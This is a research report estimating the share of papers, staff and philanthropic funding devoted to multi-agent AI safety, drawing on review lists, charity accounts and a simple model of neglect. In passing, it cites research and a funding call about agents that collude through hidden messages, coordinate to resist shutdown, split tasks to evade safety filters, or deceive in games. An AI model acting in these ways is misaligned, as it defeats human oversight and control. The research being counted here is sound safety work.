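The three works that clearly meet the narrow rule are the risk report by Hammond and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*. The middle rule adds *AgentBreeder*, on the safety risks of agent teams, and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, on collusion among agents. The broad rule adds nine more. Five of these, including *Democratic AI is Possible* and *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, are about people with different values. The other four include *Gradual Disempowerment* and a piece by Critch on the multiplicity thesis.

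Most of the doubtful cases under the narrow and middle rules concern several agents, but their titles mention no harm. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, for instance, uses evolutionary game theory, and only its abstract or introduction could show whether it has a safety aim. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* is by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, whose later paper on safe Pareto improvements failed the safety-aim test.

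*Moloch's Bargain*, which is about language models that become misaligned when they compete for audiences, is hard to classify under the interaction-harm test. If competition teaches each model to deceive people, the models are no longer safe on their own, so it is debatable whether the harm comes from interaction. The paper passes the broad rule either way because it has a safety aim and involves several systems.

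Ten of the 51 works fail all three rules even on a generous reading. One of them, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, is among the nine papers listed in Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?*, but the paper's title suggests agents that each help one person rather than a group with conflicting aims.

The eight entries outside the recount could raise each figure by at most one percentage point. Reading the abstracts and introductions of all 59 works would take about three hours and settle most of the doubtful cases.

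The recount also needs to include relevant work filed under other headings. Debate has its own agenda of six entries in a section called "Make AI solve it", and debate papers pass the broad rule. At least three more titles that would pass are under evaluations:

- *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*
- *Among Us*, which tests for deception by agents in a social game
- *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, on agents in social dilemmas

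These nine bring the clear passes under the broad rule to 23, or 3.0% of the list. Adding every doubtful case and the eight remaining entries would give 58, or 7.5%. So the 8% for the whole section is higher than even a generous count under the broad rule, despite the work the section leaves out.

Under the middle rule, the range of 0.6% to 3.4% includes both conference results, 0.9% from Silva and Oduro and 1.9% from the tracker. So the review provides no good evidence that multi-agent safety makes up a larger share of the dedicated safety field's papers than of conference authors' papers, though the range is wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction.

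### How many people work on it

The review's staffing estimates are useful because neither conference study measures people at all. The first five agendas in the table add up to 35 to 55 FTEs, and "Aligning what?" brings the total to 40 to 65. Arb Research gives these figures for some other agendas:

| Agenda | Entries | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training models by adjusting their outputs) | 43 | Over 500 |
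| Red-teaming | 57 | 100+ |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100+ |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 11 | 50–100 |
| Evaluations of deception | 13 | 30–80 |
| Multi-agent first, all six agendas | 62 | 40–65 |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and alignment) | 6 | 3 |

Iterative alignment has more than seven times as many people as "Multi-agent first" but fewer entries. Most of its researchers work on post-training teams at AI companies, where they spend much of their time improving products and may publish little of their work. Multi-agent work's share is therefore far larger when measured by entries than by people.

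The three largest agendas have at least 700 FTEs between them, which puts an upper limit on the share of people in multi-agent work. If nobody worked on any of the others, 65 FTEs in multi-agent work would be 8.5% of the total, and the 20 to 25 FTEs in the two agendas on multiple AIs would be about 3%. The true shares must be lower, since this calculation leaves out dozens of agendas. However, the result depends on counting company post-training teams as safety researchers. The editors say that the figure of 500 is right only "in some sense", and a critic could reasonably exclude most of these people.

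Adding the six multi-agent estimates may also count some people more than once. Seven of the nine names under tools for multiple AIs also appear under theory for multiple AIs, including Hammond, Oesterheld and Critch. All ten names under "Aligning what?", some of which are organisations, also appear under theory, and Critch is listed under all three.

The editors don't say whether they divided the time of people listed under more than one agenda. If they did, theory, tools and "Aligning what?" have 25 to 35 FTEs in total. If they counted everyone in full each time, and the names are representative, the real figure could be as low as 12 or 13. That is an extreme case, since the lists give only some of the people in each agenda, but the total of 40 to 65 could still be much too high.

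The estimates also come from public information and about two hours of work per agenda. They are good enough to show that far fewer people work on multi-agent problems than on iterative alignment or red-teaming. A precise percentage would require asking the researchers how they spend their time.

### The 2023 and 2024 editions

Earlier editions had no top-level section for multi-agent work. In the first, from 2023, Gavin included any agenda the editors had heard of that somebody had recently worked on. Cooperation was the last of several topics under "Theory". The equivalent of four full-time staff at Alignment of Complex Systems were studying how language models interact, but the edition listed their work under evaluations. It described one of the group's aims as directing research towards interactions in large systems, "in contrast to the current singleton focus". Critch and Krueger had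 made much the same complaint in 2020, and neither source gave a count to support it.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gave cooperation its own subsection, still under "Theory". It had three main entries with staffing estimates:

- pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence, 10–50 FTEs
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, 10–50 FTEs
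- a group around Conitzer, Oesterheld and Kovarik that works on game theory for AI, 1–10 FTEs

The total of 21 to 110 FTEs contains the 2025 total of 40 to 65, so the staffing estimates give no evidence of growth, but their ranges are too wide to rule it out.

The 2024 edition listed other multi-agent work in different sections. Its red-teaming section included papers on secret collusion between models, attacks that spread from one model to another, and criminals who combine several safe models. Work by Kulveit, Ngo and others on how agents form larger agents was under "Understanding agency", but in 2025 both researchers appeared under "Multi-agent first". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* moved from iterative alignment in the 2024 edition to aligning to context in the next, so it counted as multi-agent work only in 2025.

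It was also unclear which work belonged in the review at all. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* who worked on collective intelligence wrote that their work was "not really 'technical AI safety'", although it addressed problems that the review used to classify safety research. Including or excluding such work changes the multi-agent share.

### Growth, regrouping and a wider search

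The review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The editors say the last increase happened because they "looked harder and the field has grown". They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from the wider search. The editors spent about one hour on each agenda in 2024 and about two in 2025.

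The 62 entries of 2025 cannot be compared directly with the few under "Understand cooperation" in 2024, because the new heading includes work that used to be listed elsewhere. A fairer comparison counts only work on multiple AI systems. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the game-theory group had six listed outputs between them, and at least four of the red-teaming papers were about several interacting models. Those ten were 3.3% of about 300 links. In 2025, the two agendas on multiple AIs had 24 entries, or 3.0% of about 800.

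The number of entries on multiple AIs therefore more than doubled, but the whole list grew slightly faster. Both figures are rough, because a few more relevant papers in 2024 would noticeably raise that year's share, and the 2025 figure excludes multi-agent papers listed under red-teaming and evaluations, while the 2024 figure includes some such papers. The safest reading is that multi-agent work grew along with the list, mostly because the editors searched more widely, and that the new heading made it look like a larger part of the field.

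The new heading still reflects a change in how the editors see the field. They based the 2025 structure on the previous year's list, their own expertise and an initial collection of papers, and changed it "to accommodate shifts in the domain". They evidently thought that work on many agents and many people had become distinct enough for its own section. That judgement concerns how research fits together, and it could be correct even if the share of research devoted to such work had stayed the same.

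No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October, which is not surprising because the 2025 edition covered work up to the end of November. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one of its makers wrote that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year. Comparing years would then require saved copies of the list. The editors have also warned that they will need to adapt their categories, so measuring growth after 2025 would involve applying one set of categories to every edition. This work could start now with the 2024 and 2025 lists, which the editors have published as spreadsheets.

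## Grants for multi-agent safety and their share of AI safety funding

Grant lists and charity accounts, which give a partial picture of funding, suggest that multi-agent safety received between 0.3% and 4.3% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. The range is wide because only one funder in the estimate specialises in the topic, and the figures for the others' spending on it are mostly assumptions.

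### Seventeen grants from one foundation

The specialist funder is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity. It published a list of twelve research grants in December 2024 and added five more in July 2025. The table below converts pounds at $1.27, euros at $1.10 and Swedish kronor at $0.10, and divides each grant equally among the project's calendar years. The grant to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, counts as $100,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. The last column applies the middle rule (several AI systems, harm from their interaction, and a safety aim) to the foundation's grant summaries.

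| Recipient and subject | Award | Years | Per year | Middle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, FOCAL | $500,000 | 2021–25 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Oxford, learning among several agents | £166,370 | 2021–23 | $70,000 | Doubtful |
| MIT, Melting Pot contest | $134,175 | 2023–24 | $67,000 | Doubtful |
| University College London, influencing how opponents learn | £10,000 | 2023 | $13,000 | Doubtful |
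| Cornell, intentions of agents | $123,682 | 2023–25 | $41,000 | Doubtful |
| Bonn, spontaneous cooperation | €172,000 | 2023–25 | $63,000 | Doubtful |
| Washington and Berkeley, negotiation by language models | $450,000 | 2023–25 | $150,000 | Doubtful |
| Harvard, leaders that promote cooperation | $140,000 | 2024 | $140,000 | Doubtful |
| Harvard, combining many people's preferences | $233,264 | 2024–25 | $117,000 | No |
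| Stanford, judging who helps and who hinders | $500,000 | 2024–25 | $250,000 | Doubtful |
| Michigan, measuring cooperation | $347,424 | 2024–26 | $116,000 | Doubtful |
| Washington, norms among agents | $293,574 | 2024–26 | $98,000 | Doubtful |
| New York University, adapting to new teams | $150,974 | 2024–25 | $75,000 | Doubtful |
| Harvard, humanitarian negotiation | $213,707 | 2024–27 | $53,000 | No |
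| Center on Long-Term Risk, spite and similar goals | £74,344 | 2025–26 | $47,000 | Doubtful |
| Uppsala, coercion by AI | 639,830 kronor | 2025–26 | $32,000 | Doubtful |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), risks to peace | 373,000 kronor | 2025 | $37,000 | Yes |

The 17 grants total $3.70 million. Only two, worth $0.54 million together, clearly meet the middle rule. One funds FOCAL, which aims to prevent "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", and the other funds SIPRI's study of how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace.

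Two Harvard projects clearly do not qualify. One aligns an AI system with a group of people instead of an individual, so it would meet only the broad rule. The other uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to help human negotiators build coalitions in humanitarian crises, and its summary mentions no harm from AI.

The remaining 13 grants, worth $2.71 million, are doubtful. Most of their summaries describe agents that cooperate or compete, without mentioning harm. The Uppsala grant's summary does mention harm but doesn't specify how it would arise. Sophia Hatz, who leads the project, wants to measure the capabilities that would let an AI system coerce others. The project fails the interaction-harm test if the harm is misuse, such as a criminal using one system to threaten people, but passes if the harm comes from interaction, such as one company's purchasing agent threatening another's. The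 foundation also notes that some of these capabilities help agents cooperate, for example by making their promises credible.

The Uppsala grant is only $32,000 a year and hardly affects the total, but the 13 doubtful grants together affect it a lot. Counting only the two clear passes would reduce the 2024 figure from $1.27 million to $0.10 million. That would probably be too strict, because a one-paragraph summary is weak evidence that a project has no safety aim, and the foundation's charitable objectives include protecting public safety. The estimates below therefore count all 17 grants.

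### Dating the money

The foundation's accounts give quite a different picture of the same grants.

| Year | The 17 grants, spread over their projects | All grants charged in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.17 million | – |
| 2022 | $0.17 million | $0.02 million (July to December) |
| 2023 | $0.50 million | $2.30 million |
| 2024 | $1.27 million | $1.31 million |
| 2025 | $1.18 million | – |
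| 2026 | $0.35 million | – |

Another $0.05 million falls in 2027. The drop after 2024 in the middle column is mostly due to missing grants. The July 2025 list left out four grants the foundation had already made that year, and it predates any later ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records £1,811,577 in grants, and the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records £1,028,238. Both reports count a grant in full in the year it is offered, unless the recipient still has to meet conditions. For instance, Harvard's humanitarian project runs until 2027, but the 2024 accounts apparently include its whole cost as a grant of £169,401. The foundation's support for multi-agent work therefore fell by over 40% between 2023 and 2024 if one counts grants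 when they are offered, but more than doubled if one spreads them over their projects.

Grants may also be paid later than the year in which they are awarded. At the end of 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation had £1.53 million in accruals and deferred income, compared with £5,400 a year earlier. Most of this was probably money promised to universities but not yet paid. If so, the universities had received only about £0.3 million of that year's £1.81 million in grants.

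Published totals for a single year can differ because they cover different things. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives £657,000 in new grants for 2024, a little over a third less than the accounts. That figure covers three research projects, chosen from about 350 applications. The accounts also include £278,142 for PhD fellowships and smaller sums for training programmes, a contest and conference attendance. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* gives £750,100 for the same year because it counts only grants to institutions, which leaves out the fellowships.

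The Cornell grant is almost exactly twice as large in the 2023 accounts as on the foundation's website. The website gives $123,682, while the accounts record £194,277. That is about $247,400 at $1.273 to the pound, the rate implied by the accounts' record of Stanford's $500,000 as £392,695. Perhaps the website gives only half of a larger award, or someone entered the grant twice. Using the larger figure would add about $41,000 a year from 2023 to 2025.

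### The founding commitment

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes itself as backed by a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. This confirms the figure usually given for its founding money, but it does not show how much the foundation spent in any year. Between July 2022 and December 2024, it spent £4.17 million ($5.3 million) in total, including salaries and events. Counting the whole $15 million in 2021, when the first grants began, would make that year's figure almost 90 times the $0.17 million above.

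The commitment is also easy to count twice. The 2023 accounts list a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, and the 2024 accounts list one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The amounts match at $1.27 to the pound, so this is almost certainly a single commitment from a funder that changed its name. It is presumably part of the $15 million too. Adding all three figures would give an inflated total of $37.8 million.

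Database errors can also understate funding. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023), an entry in a directory of technology projects, lists Polaris as the funder and "$ 15.00" as the amount, presumably because someone left out the word "million". A program that summed the directory's entries would therefore miss almost all of the largest known commitment to cooperative AI.

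A commitment can also go unspent for lack of suitable projects. In its 2023 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals". It recorded £1.03 million as expenditure for that year, including the fellowships.

### The 2026 call and other funders

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners launched a much larger fund, offering up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents that different people or organisations deploy (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder; Google DeepMind; ARIA, a British government research agency; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

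The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* accepts applications for projects in two size ranges, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, each lasting one or two years. At the maximum award, the fund could support 10 large projects or 33 small ones. The full $10 million is 2.7 times the combined value of all 17 earlier grants.

The call is also a much clearer case of multi-agent safety than most of those grants. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* asks for work in four areas:

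- realistic environments in which to test groups of agents
- the science of how such groups behave and fail
- infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitments
- methods for overseeing and controlling groups of agents

The call's examples include agents that coordinate to resist shutdown, collude through hidden messages, or divide a task so that it triggers no single agent's safety filter. Because the call focuses on agents with different principals, many of its projects should meet even the narrow rule.

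Google DeepMind, one of the partners, says in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that its focus over the past decade has been making "individual AI models more capable, helpful and safe". Critch and Krueger made a similar observation about the field in 2020, but DeepMind's statement describes one company and covers capabilities as well as safety.

Applications closed in August, with decisions due in the autumn. By early October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no awards on its blog. The $10 million is therefore an upper limit on future awards, and recipients will probably spend most of it in 2027 and 2028.

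Awards from other funders are harder to add. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, has a funding area for multi-agent safety. Its past projects include tests of whether agents collude through hidden messages and whether they exploit others in negotiations. The area also includes upkeep of a web application for scenario workshops and a project on agents that are part of the environment they act in, which could concern a single agent. Foresight does not give amounts for these projects, so a total could not be calculated even if they were all classified correctly.

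The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on behalf of donors, has published amounts, but the available breakdown is too coarse to show how much went to multi-agent safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts its 2025 total at $34 million for 89 organisations, with 86% for AI. It assigns each organisation to one or two cause areas after a brief look at the organisation's website. An organisation that studies bargaining between agents and one that studies the inner workings of a single model would both go under AI.

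Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has probably been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety over the past decade. It publishes only some of its grants. A few of the published ones surely support multi-agent work, but finding them would require reading grant descriptions one by one, and many grants pay for an organisation's general costs. Publicly funded programmes are also hard to classify. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, for example, concerns secure contracts between agents, so some of its budget might count as multi-agent safety. The estimate below excludes that budget except for whatever ARIA contributes to the call.

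### Total funding for AI safety

Total AI safety funding, the denominator, also has to come from incomplete sources. The main one for 2024 is Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written page that needs checking against grant databases. It lists Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending as about $50 million in 2024 and $336 million since 2014, and gives the $336 million as about 60% of external funding. A table on the same page seems to list annual spending as $65 million. Longterm Wiki rates the quality of its own profile of Coefficient Giving at 55 out of 100.

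If Coefficient Giving also provided 60% of the total in 2024, the total was between $83 million ($50 million ÷ 0.6) and $108 million ($65 million ÷ 0.6). According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview, an organisation that advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Longview's 2024 figure was probably about $30 million or less, and adding Coefficient Giving's $50 million gives roughly $80 million, close to the lower figure above. The estimate uses a range of $80–110 million.

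The 2025 total is clearly higher, but by an uncertain amount. Longview's $60 million and SFF's $29 million for AI (86% of $34 million) add up to $89 million. Coefficient Giving's contribution is the largest unknown. It gave around $1 billion across all causes, and the bulletin's compiler could not determine how much went to AI safety through private grants. If the amount was between $50 million, the same as in 2024, and $250 million, a quarter of its giving, the total is about $140–340 million.

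For 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That is an increase of $177 million in half a year, or $354 million for the full year if the second half matches the first. If SFF and Coefficient Giving stay in their 2025 ranges, the total for 2026 would be about $430–630 million. This is the least reliable of the totals, because a few very large gifts in one half-year may not recur in the next.

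### Low and high shares by year

The low numerator contains only the 17 published grants, spread over their projects. The high numerator contains all the foundation's spending, the whole 2026 call and an allowance for other funders' multi-agent grants. The following table shows where each figure comes from.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 grants | $0.17–1.27 million a year | Published, with assumed exchange rates |
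| Foundation's spending, 2023 | $2.98 million | Accounts |
| Foundation's spending, 2024 | $2.20 million | Accounts |
| Foundation's spending, 2025 and 2026 | $3.0 million a year | Assumed equal to its 2024 income |
| Other funders' multi-agent grants | $3.0 million a year | Assumed |
| The 2026 call | $10 million, all in 2026 | Published maximum, assumed date |
| Total funding, 2021–2023 | $80–110 million a year | Assumed equal to 2024 |
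| Total funding, 2024 | $80–110 million | Longterm Wiki and the bulletin, with assumptions |
| Total funding, 2025 | $140–340 million | Published except for Coefficient Giving |
| Total funding, 2026 | $430–630 million | Mostly extrapolated |

The $3.0 million allowance would pay for 20 people at $150,000 each. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 20 to 25 people worked on the two agendas about multiple AI systems in 2025, so the allowance would cover most of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation already pays some of these people, so the allowance is generous for recent years, which is appropriate for a high estimate.

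For 2021 and 2022, the high numerator is the published grants plus the allowance. For 2022, it also includes the foundation's running costs in the second half of the year.

| Year | Low numerator | High numerator | Total funding | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.17 million | $3.2 million | $80–110 million | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | $0.17 million | $3.3 million | $80–110 million | 0.2% | 4.1% |
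| 2023 | $0.50 million | $6.0 million | $80–110 million | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 2024 | $1.27 million | $5.2 million | $80–110 million | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| 2025 | $1.18 million | $6.0 million | $140–340 million | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 2026 | $0.35 million | $16.0 million | $430–630 million | 0.1% | 3.7% |

The low share is the low numerator divided by the higher total, and the high share is the high numerator divided by the lower total. For 2025:

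- low share = 1.18 ÷ (60 + 29 + 250) = 0.3%
- high share = (3.0 + 3.0) ÷ (60 + 29 + 50) = 4.3%

The table has no row for 2020 because the foundation made its first grants in 2021. The high shares for 2021 and 2022 are little more than guesses, since the allowance makes up over 90% of their numerators. In 2025 the allowance makes up half of the numerator, and without it the high share would be 2.2%.

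The table is unsuitable for measuring a trend. The low numerator and the low share both rise more than sevenfold between 2021 and 2024 because the foundation was growing while the assumed total stayed constant. Both then fall because the grant lists stop in mid-2025. Comparing only commitments would give a different pattern. Coefficient Giving also records its grants by date of award, so the grants in the foundation's accounts are the fairest match. They were 2.1–2.9% of total funding in 2023 and 1.2–1.6% in 2024.

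The size of the share is more certain than whether it rose or fell. Even with the lower total for AI safety funding in 2025, multi-agent safety would have needed $14 million to reach 10%, more than twice the high estimate. The 2025 range for the funding share includes the shares of papers in both conference studies, 0.9% and 1.9%, so there is no good evidence that philanthropists favour multi-agent work more or less than conference authors do.

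The new call might not raise the share much. Ten million dollars is a lot for this topic, but it is only 2.3% of the lower total for 2026. If Longview's rapid growth continues and little of the new money goes to multi-agent work, the topic could receive far more money than before and still have a smaller share.

### Regrants, general support and company budgets

Some money passes through several organisations before it reaches a researcher. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave £54,544 to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and £14,533 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) describes both partnerships. The foundation's money came from Macroscopic Ventures. A total that included Macroscopic's payment to the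 foundation, the foundation's grant to MATS and MATS's spending on fellows would count the £54,544 three times.

The high estimate for 2026 may include the same double counting. For example, if the foundation contributes $1 million of its own budget to the call, adding the whole budget to the whole call counts that million twice. Removing the duplicate would lower the high share from 3.7% to 3.5%. The denominator also includes double counting whenever a large funder supports a smaller one and both publish their grants. Counting the money only once, preferably when it reaches the organisation that does the research, would fix both figures.

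Regranting also makes fellowship costs hard to estimate. The 2024 accounts record £278,142 for PhD fellowships, and eight of the 16 fellows received full funding. That is about $44,000 per fully funded fellow, and *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* (2025) offers a stipend of up to $40,000 a year. So the accounts probably include only the first year of a PhD that may last four or five. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 new fellows. Paying them all the top stipend would cost $560,000 a year, which fits within the $3.0 million assumed for the foundation.

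General support for an organisation is harder to divide. Suppose SFF gives $1 million to an institute with 20 researchers, three of whom study interactions between agents. Someone could count none of the grant as multi-agent safety funding because the institute mainly works on other things, $150,000 because three of the 20 researchers work on it, or the full $1 million because the institute's website mentions multi-agent risks. These amounts are 0%, 0.5% and 3.4% of SFF's AI funding. Dividing the grant by staff time is the best of these methods, but it requires asking the institute.

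Including company budgets could change the shares more than any of these corrections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay their own staff to study groups of agents, so the costs don't appear in grant databases. If AI companies employed the equivalent of ten full-time staff on multi-agent safety at $500,000 each, they would spend $5 million a year, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation spends.

But the denominator would also have to include the companies' other safety work. Arb Research estimated over 500 FTEs for iterative alignment alone, mostly at companies. At the same cost per person, that is $250 million. Adding both amounts to the 2025 calculation would lower the high share from 4.3% to 2.8% (11 ÷ 389). These costs are hypothetical and exclude computing, which may be the largest expense. Since companies don't publish such budgets, the shares in the table cover only philanthropy and,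 through ARIA, a little public money.

### Funders credited in conference papers

Another way to estimate the share is to start with papers and see who funded them. The conference tracker searched the safety papers' acknowledgements for a list of funders, and a language model checked each match. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, appeared in 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, appeared in 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, appeared in 8.

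The developers haven't reported how many of the 120 papers are in the tracker's multi-agent subdomain, but their data would show it. At the average share of 1.9%, about two would be. Finding none would be only weak evidence of a lower share, because that would happen by chance about one time in ten. Finding six or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so it would be decent evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees publish an unusually large share of multi-agent work. For each of the other two funders, the expected number is about 0.2, which is too low to learn anything from.

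The acknowledgements could also reveal grants missing from the numerator. Someone could read the acknowledgements of all 45 multi-agent papers by hand and record every funder, including any the developers' list left out. The developers say Open Philanthropy appears in roughly ten times as many papers as any other philanthropic funder, so the Cooperative AI Foundation can appear in at most about a dozen, if their list included it. Many of the foundation's grants are also recent or still running, and their results may not have reached a conference yet.

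This method can't replace grant amounts, because an acknowledgement does not show how much the funder paid. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation spent £706 on helping people attend conferences. A paper that thanked the foundation for a plane ticket would count the same as one from FOCAL, which received $500,000. If three of Open Philanthropy's 120 papers were about multi-agent safety, that would be 2.5% of the papers. But if those three came from a single $100,000 grant and the other 117 from $20 million of grants, multi-agent safety would have received 0.5% of the money.

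## Whether a small share shows neglect

Multi-agent safety accounts for 0.9% of safety papers in one conference count and 1.9% in another. A small share isn't enough to call a topic neglected. The tracker behind the 1.9% figure also has only two papers on AI welfare, and people who agree on that number can still disagree about whether it is too low. *Neglect* means that an area receives less effort than its value warrants, so that added effort there does more good than elsewhere. Getting from a small share to neglect takes an argument:

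1. Multi-agent safety receives a small share of AI safety effort.
2. Its problems are important and tractable enough to warrant a larger share.
3. Research outside AI safety doesn't make up the difference.
4. Therefore, another researcher or dollar would do more good in multi-agent safety than in the rest of the field.

The counts are good evidence for the first premise, at least for papers. They are not evidence for the second or third, because they measure effort, not value.

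### A simple model of neglect

Suppose a field puts effort *xᵢ* into each of its areas, and the total value of its work is

V = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ.

In this model, doubling the effort in an area always adds the same value, about 0.69*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the area's weight. Going from 2 researchers to 4 adds as much value as going from 200 to 400 in an area of equal weight. The weight combines importance and tractability, so it is high if doubling the effort would prevent a lot of harm. The weights of all areas add up to 1.

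One more unit of effort in an area adds about *wᵢ/xᵢ* to the total value. If this ratio is higher in one area than in another, moving effort to the first area increases the total. The ratio is therefore the same in every area at the best division of effort. If we call this ratio λ, then *xᵢ* = *wᵢ*/λ, and adding up all areas gives a total effort of *T* = 1/λ. So *xᵢ* = *wᵢT*, which means an area's best share of effort equals its weight.

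For example, suppose the field devotes 2 of its 100 units of effort to multi-agent safety, which has a weight of 5%. Another unit there adds 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025, while another unit elsewhere adds 0.95 ÷ 98 = 0.0097, so a unit adds about 2.6 times as much in multi-agent safety. This advantage shrinks as effort moves there and disappears at 5 units.

If economists and other outsiders also do 6 units of work that is just as useful for multi-agent safety, another unit adds only 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, or about 0.64 times what it would add elsewhere. The field would then be doing too much work on multi-agent safety, even though that work is still 2% of its total.

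The table gives the value of another unit in multi-agent safety relative to the rest of the field, when the share is 2%.

| Weight of multi-agent safety | No outside work | 1 unit | 3 units | 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Two people can agree on the share and still be in opposite corners of this table.

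The next unit can have a large advantage even when the total gain from moving units is small. In the example, moving three units to reach the ideal 5% raises V by 0.016, as much as growing the whole field by 1.6% would. The factor of 2.6 is a good reason for a funder to put the next grant into multi-agent safety, but it doesn't mean the field's overall priorities are badly wrong.

These results assume that value grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grew with the square root instead, and the rest of the field consisted of 19 areas with the same weight and equal effort, the advantage would be 1.6 rather than 2.6. Some research also needs a minimum scale. If nobody can run useful experiments until somebody has built a realistic test market for agents, the first few units of effort are worth much less than a logarithm implies.

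The model also doesn't account for the order in which problems are studied. Critch accepts that understanding one system that serves one person is a good first step towards understanding many. A field that starts there could rightly have a low multi-agent share for years. But Critch points out that AI researchers once used the same reasoning to justify building capabilities first and leaving safety for later.

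He also gives a reason to start early. Governments rarely demand something that looks technically impossible, and a company can more easily call a demand impossible if the solution is ten years of research away rather than one. Early research on how to hold groups of agents accountable could therefore make later regulation possible. But researchers who start early may study agents that are not much like the ones that eventually matter.

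### One dominant system or many

People disagree about how much weight multi-agent problems deserve in large part because they expect different futures. Some expect one AI system to improve itself so quickly that it soon outperforms all the others combined, in which case almost everything depends on whether that system is safe. Others expect many systems of similar power, run by competing companies and governments.

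Suppose multi-agent safety deserves 10% of safety effort in a world with many AI systems and 1% in a world with one, and that the stakes are equal in both. Someone who considers the two worlds equally likely should give it 5.5% of the effort. Someone who puts only a 10% chance on many systems should give it 1.9%, the same share as in the conference tracker. So someone can think multi-agent problems would be very serious in a world with many systems and still be satisfied with the present share.

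The 1% is probably too low for the world with one dominant model, though. A company that runs thousands of copies of its model has many interacting agents, even if it has no rivals.

### Critch's ratings from 2020

Critch rated ten existing research areas after about two years of work on ARCHES. His helpfulness score measures how much an area helps prevent risks as serious as human extinction. It accounts for people with other aims also using the results, so an area can score low because companies would use it to deploy risky systems sooner. His neglect score compares an area's technical progress with the progress he thinks it needs. He assigned the scores with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers.

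The second column uses the labels from ARCHES, plus "zero" for settings without people. All scores are out of 10.

| Area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
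| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

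Critch orders the areas from least to most socially complex and thinks importance and neglect roughly increase in that order. His scores support this for importance but hardly for neglect. The four areas with several people or several AI systems average 5.8 for helpfulness, against 3.8 for the other six. For neglect in 2020, the averages are 4.8 and 4.5. The area he rates most neglected, agent foundations, applies in its simplest form to a single AI system.

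None of the ten areas closely matches multi-agent safety. Multi-agent reinforcement learning includes a lot of work with no safety aim, and accountability includes work on holding companies responsible for a single model.

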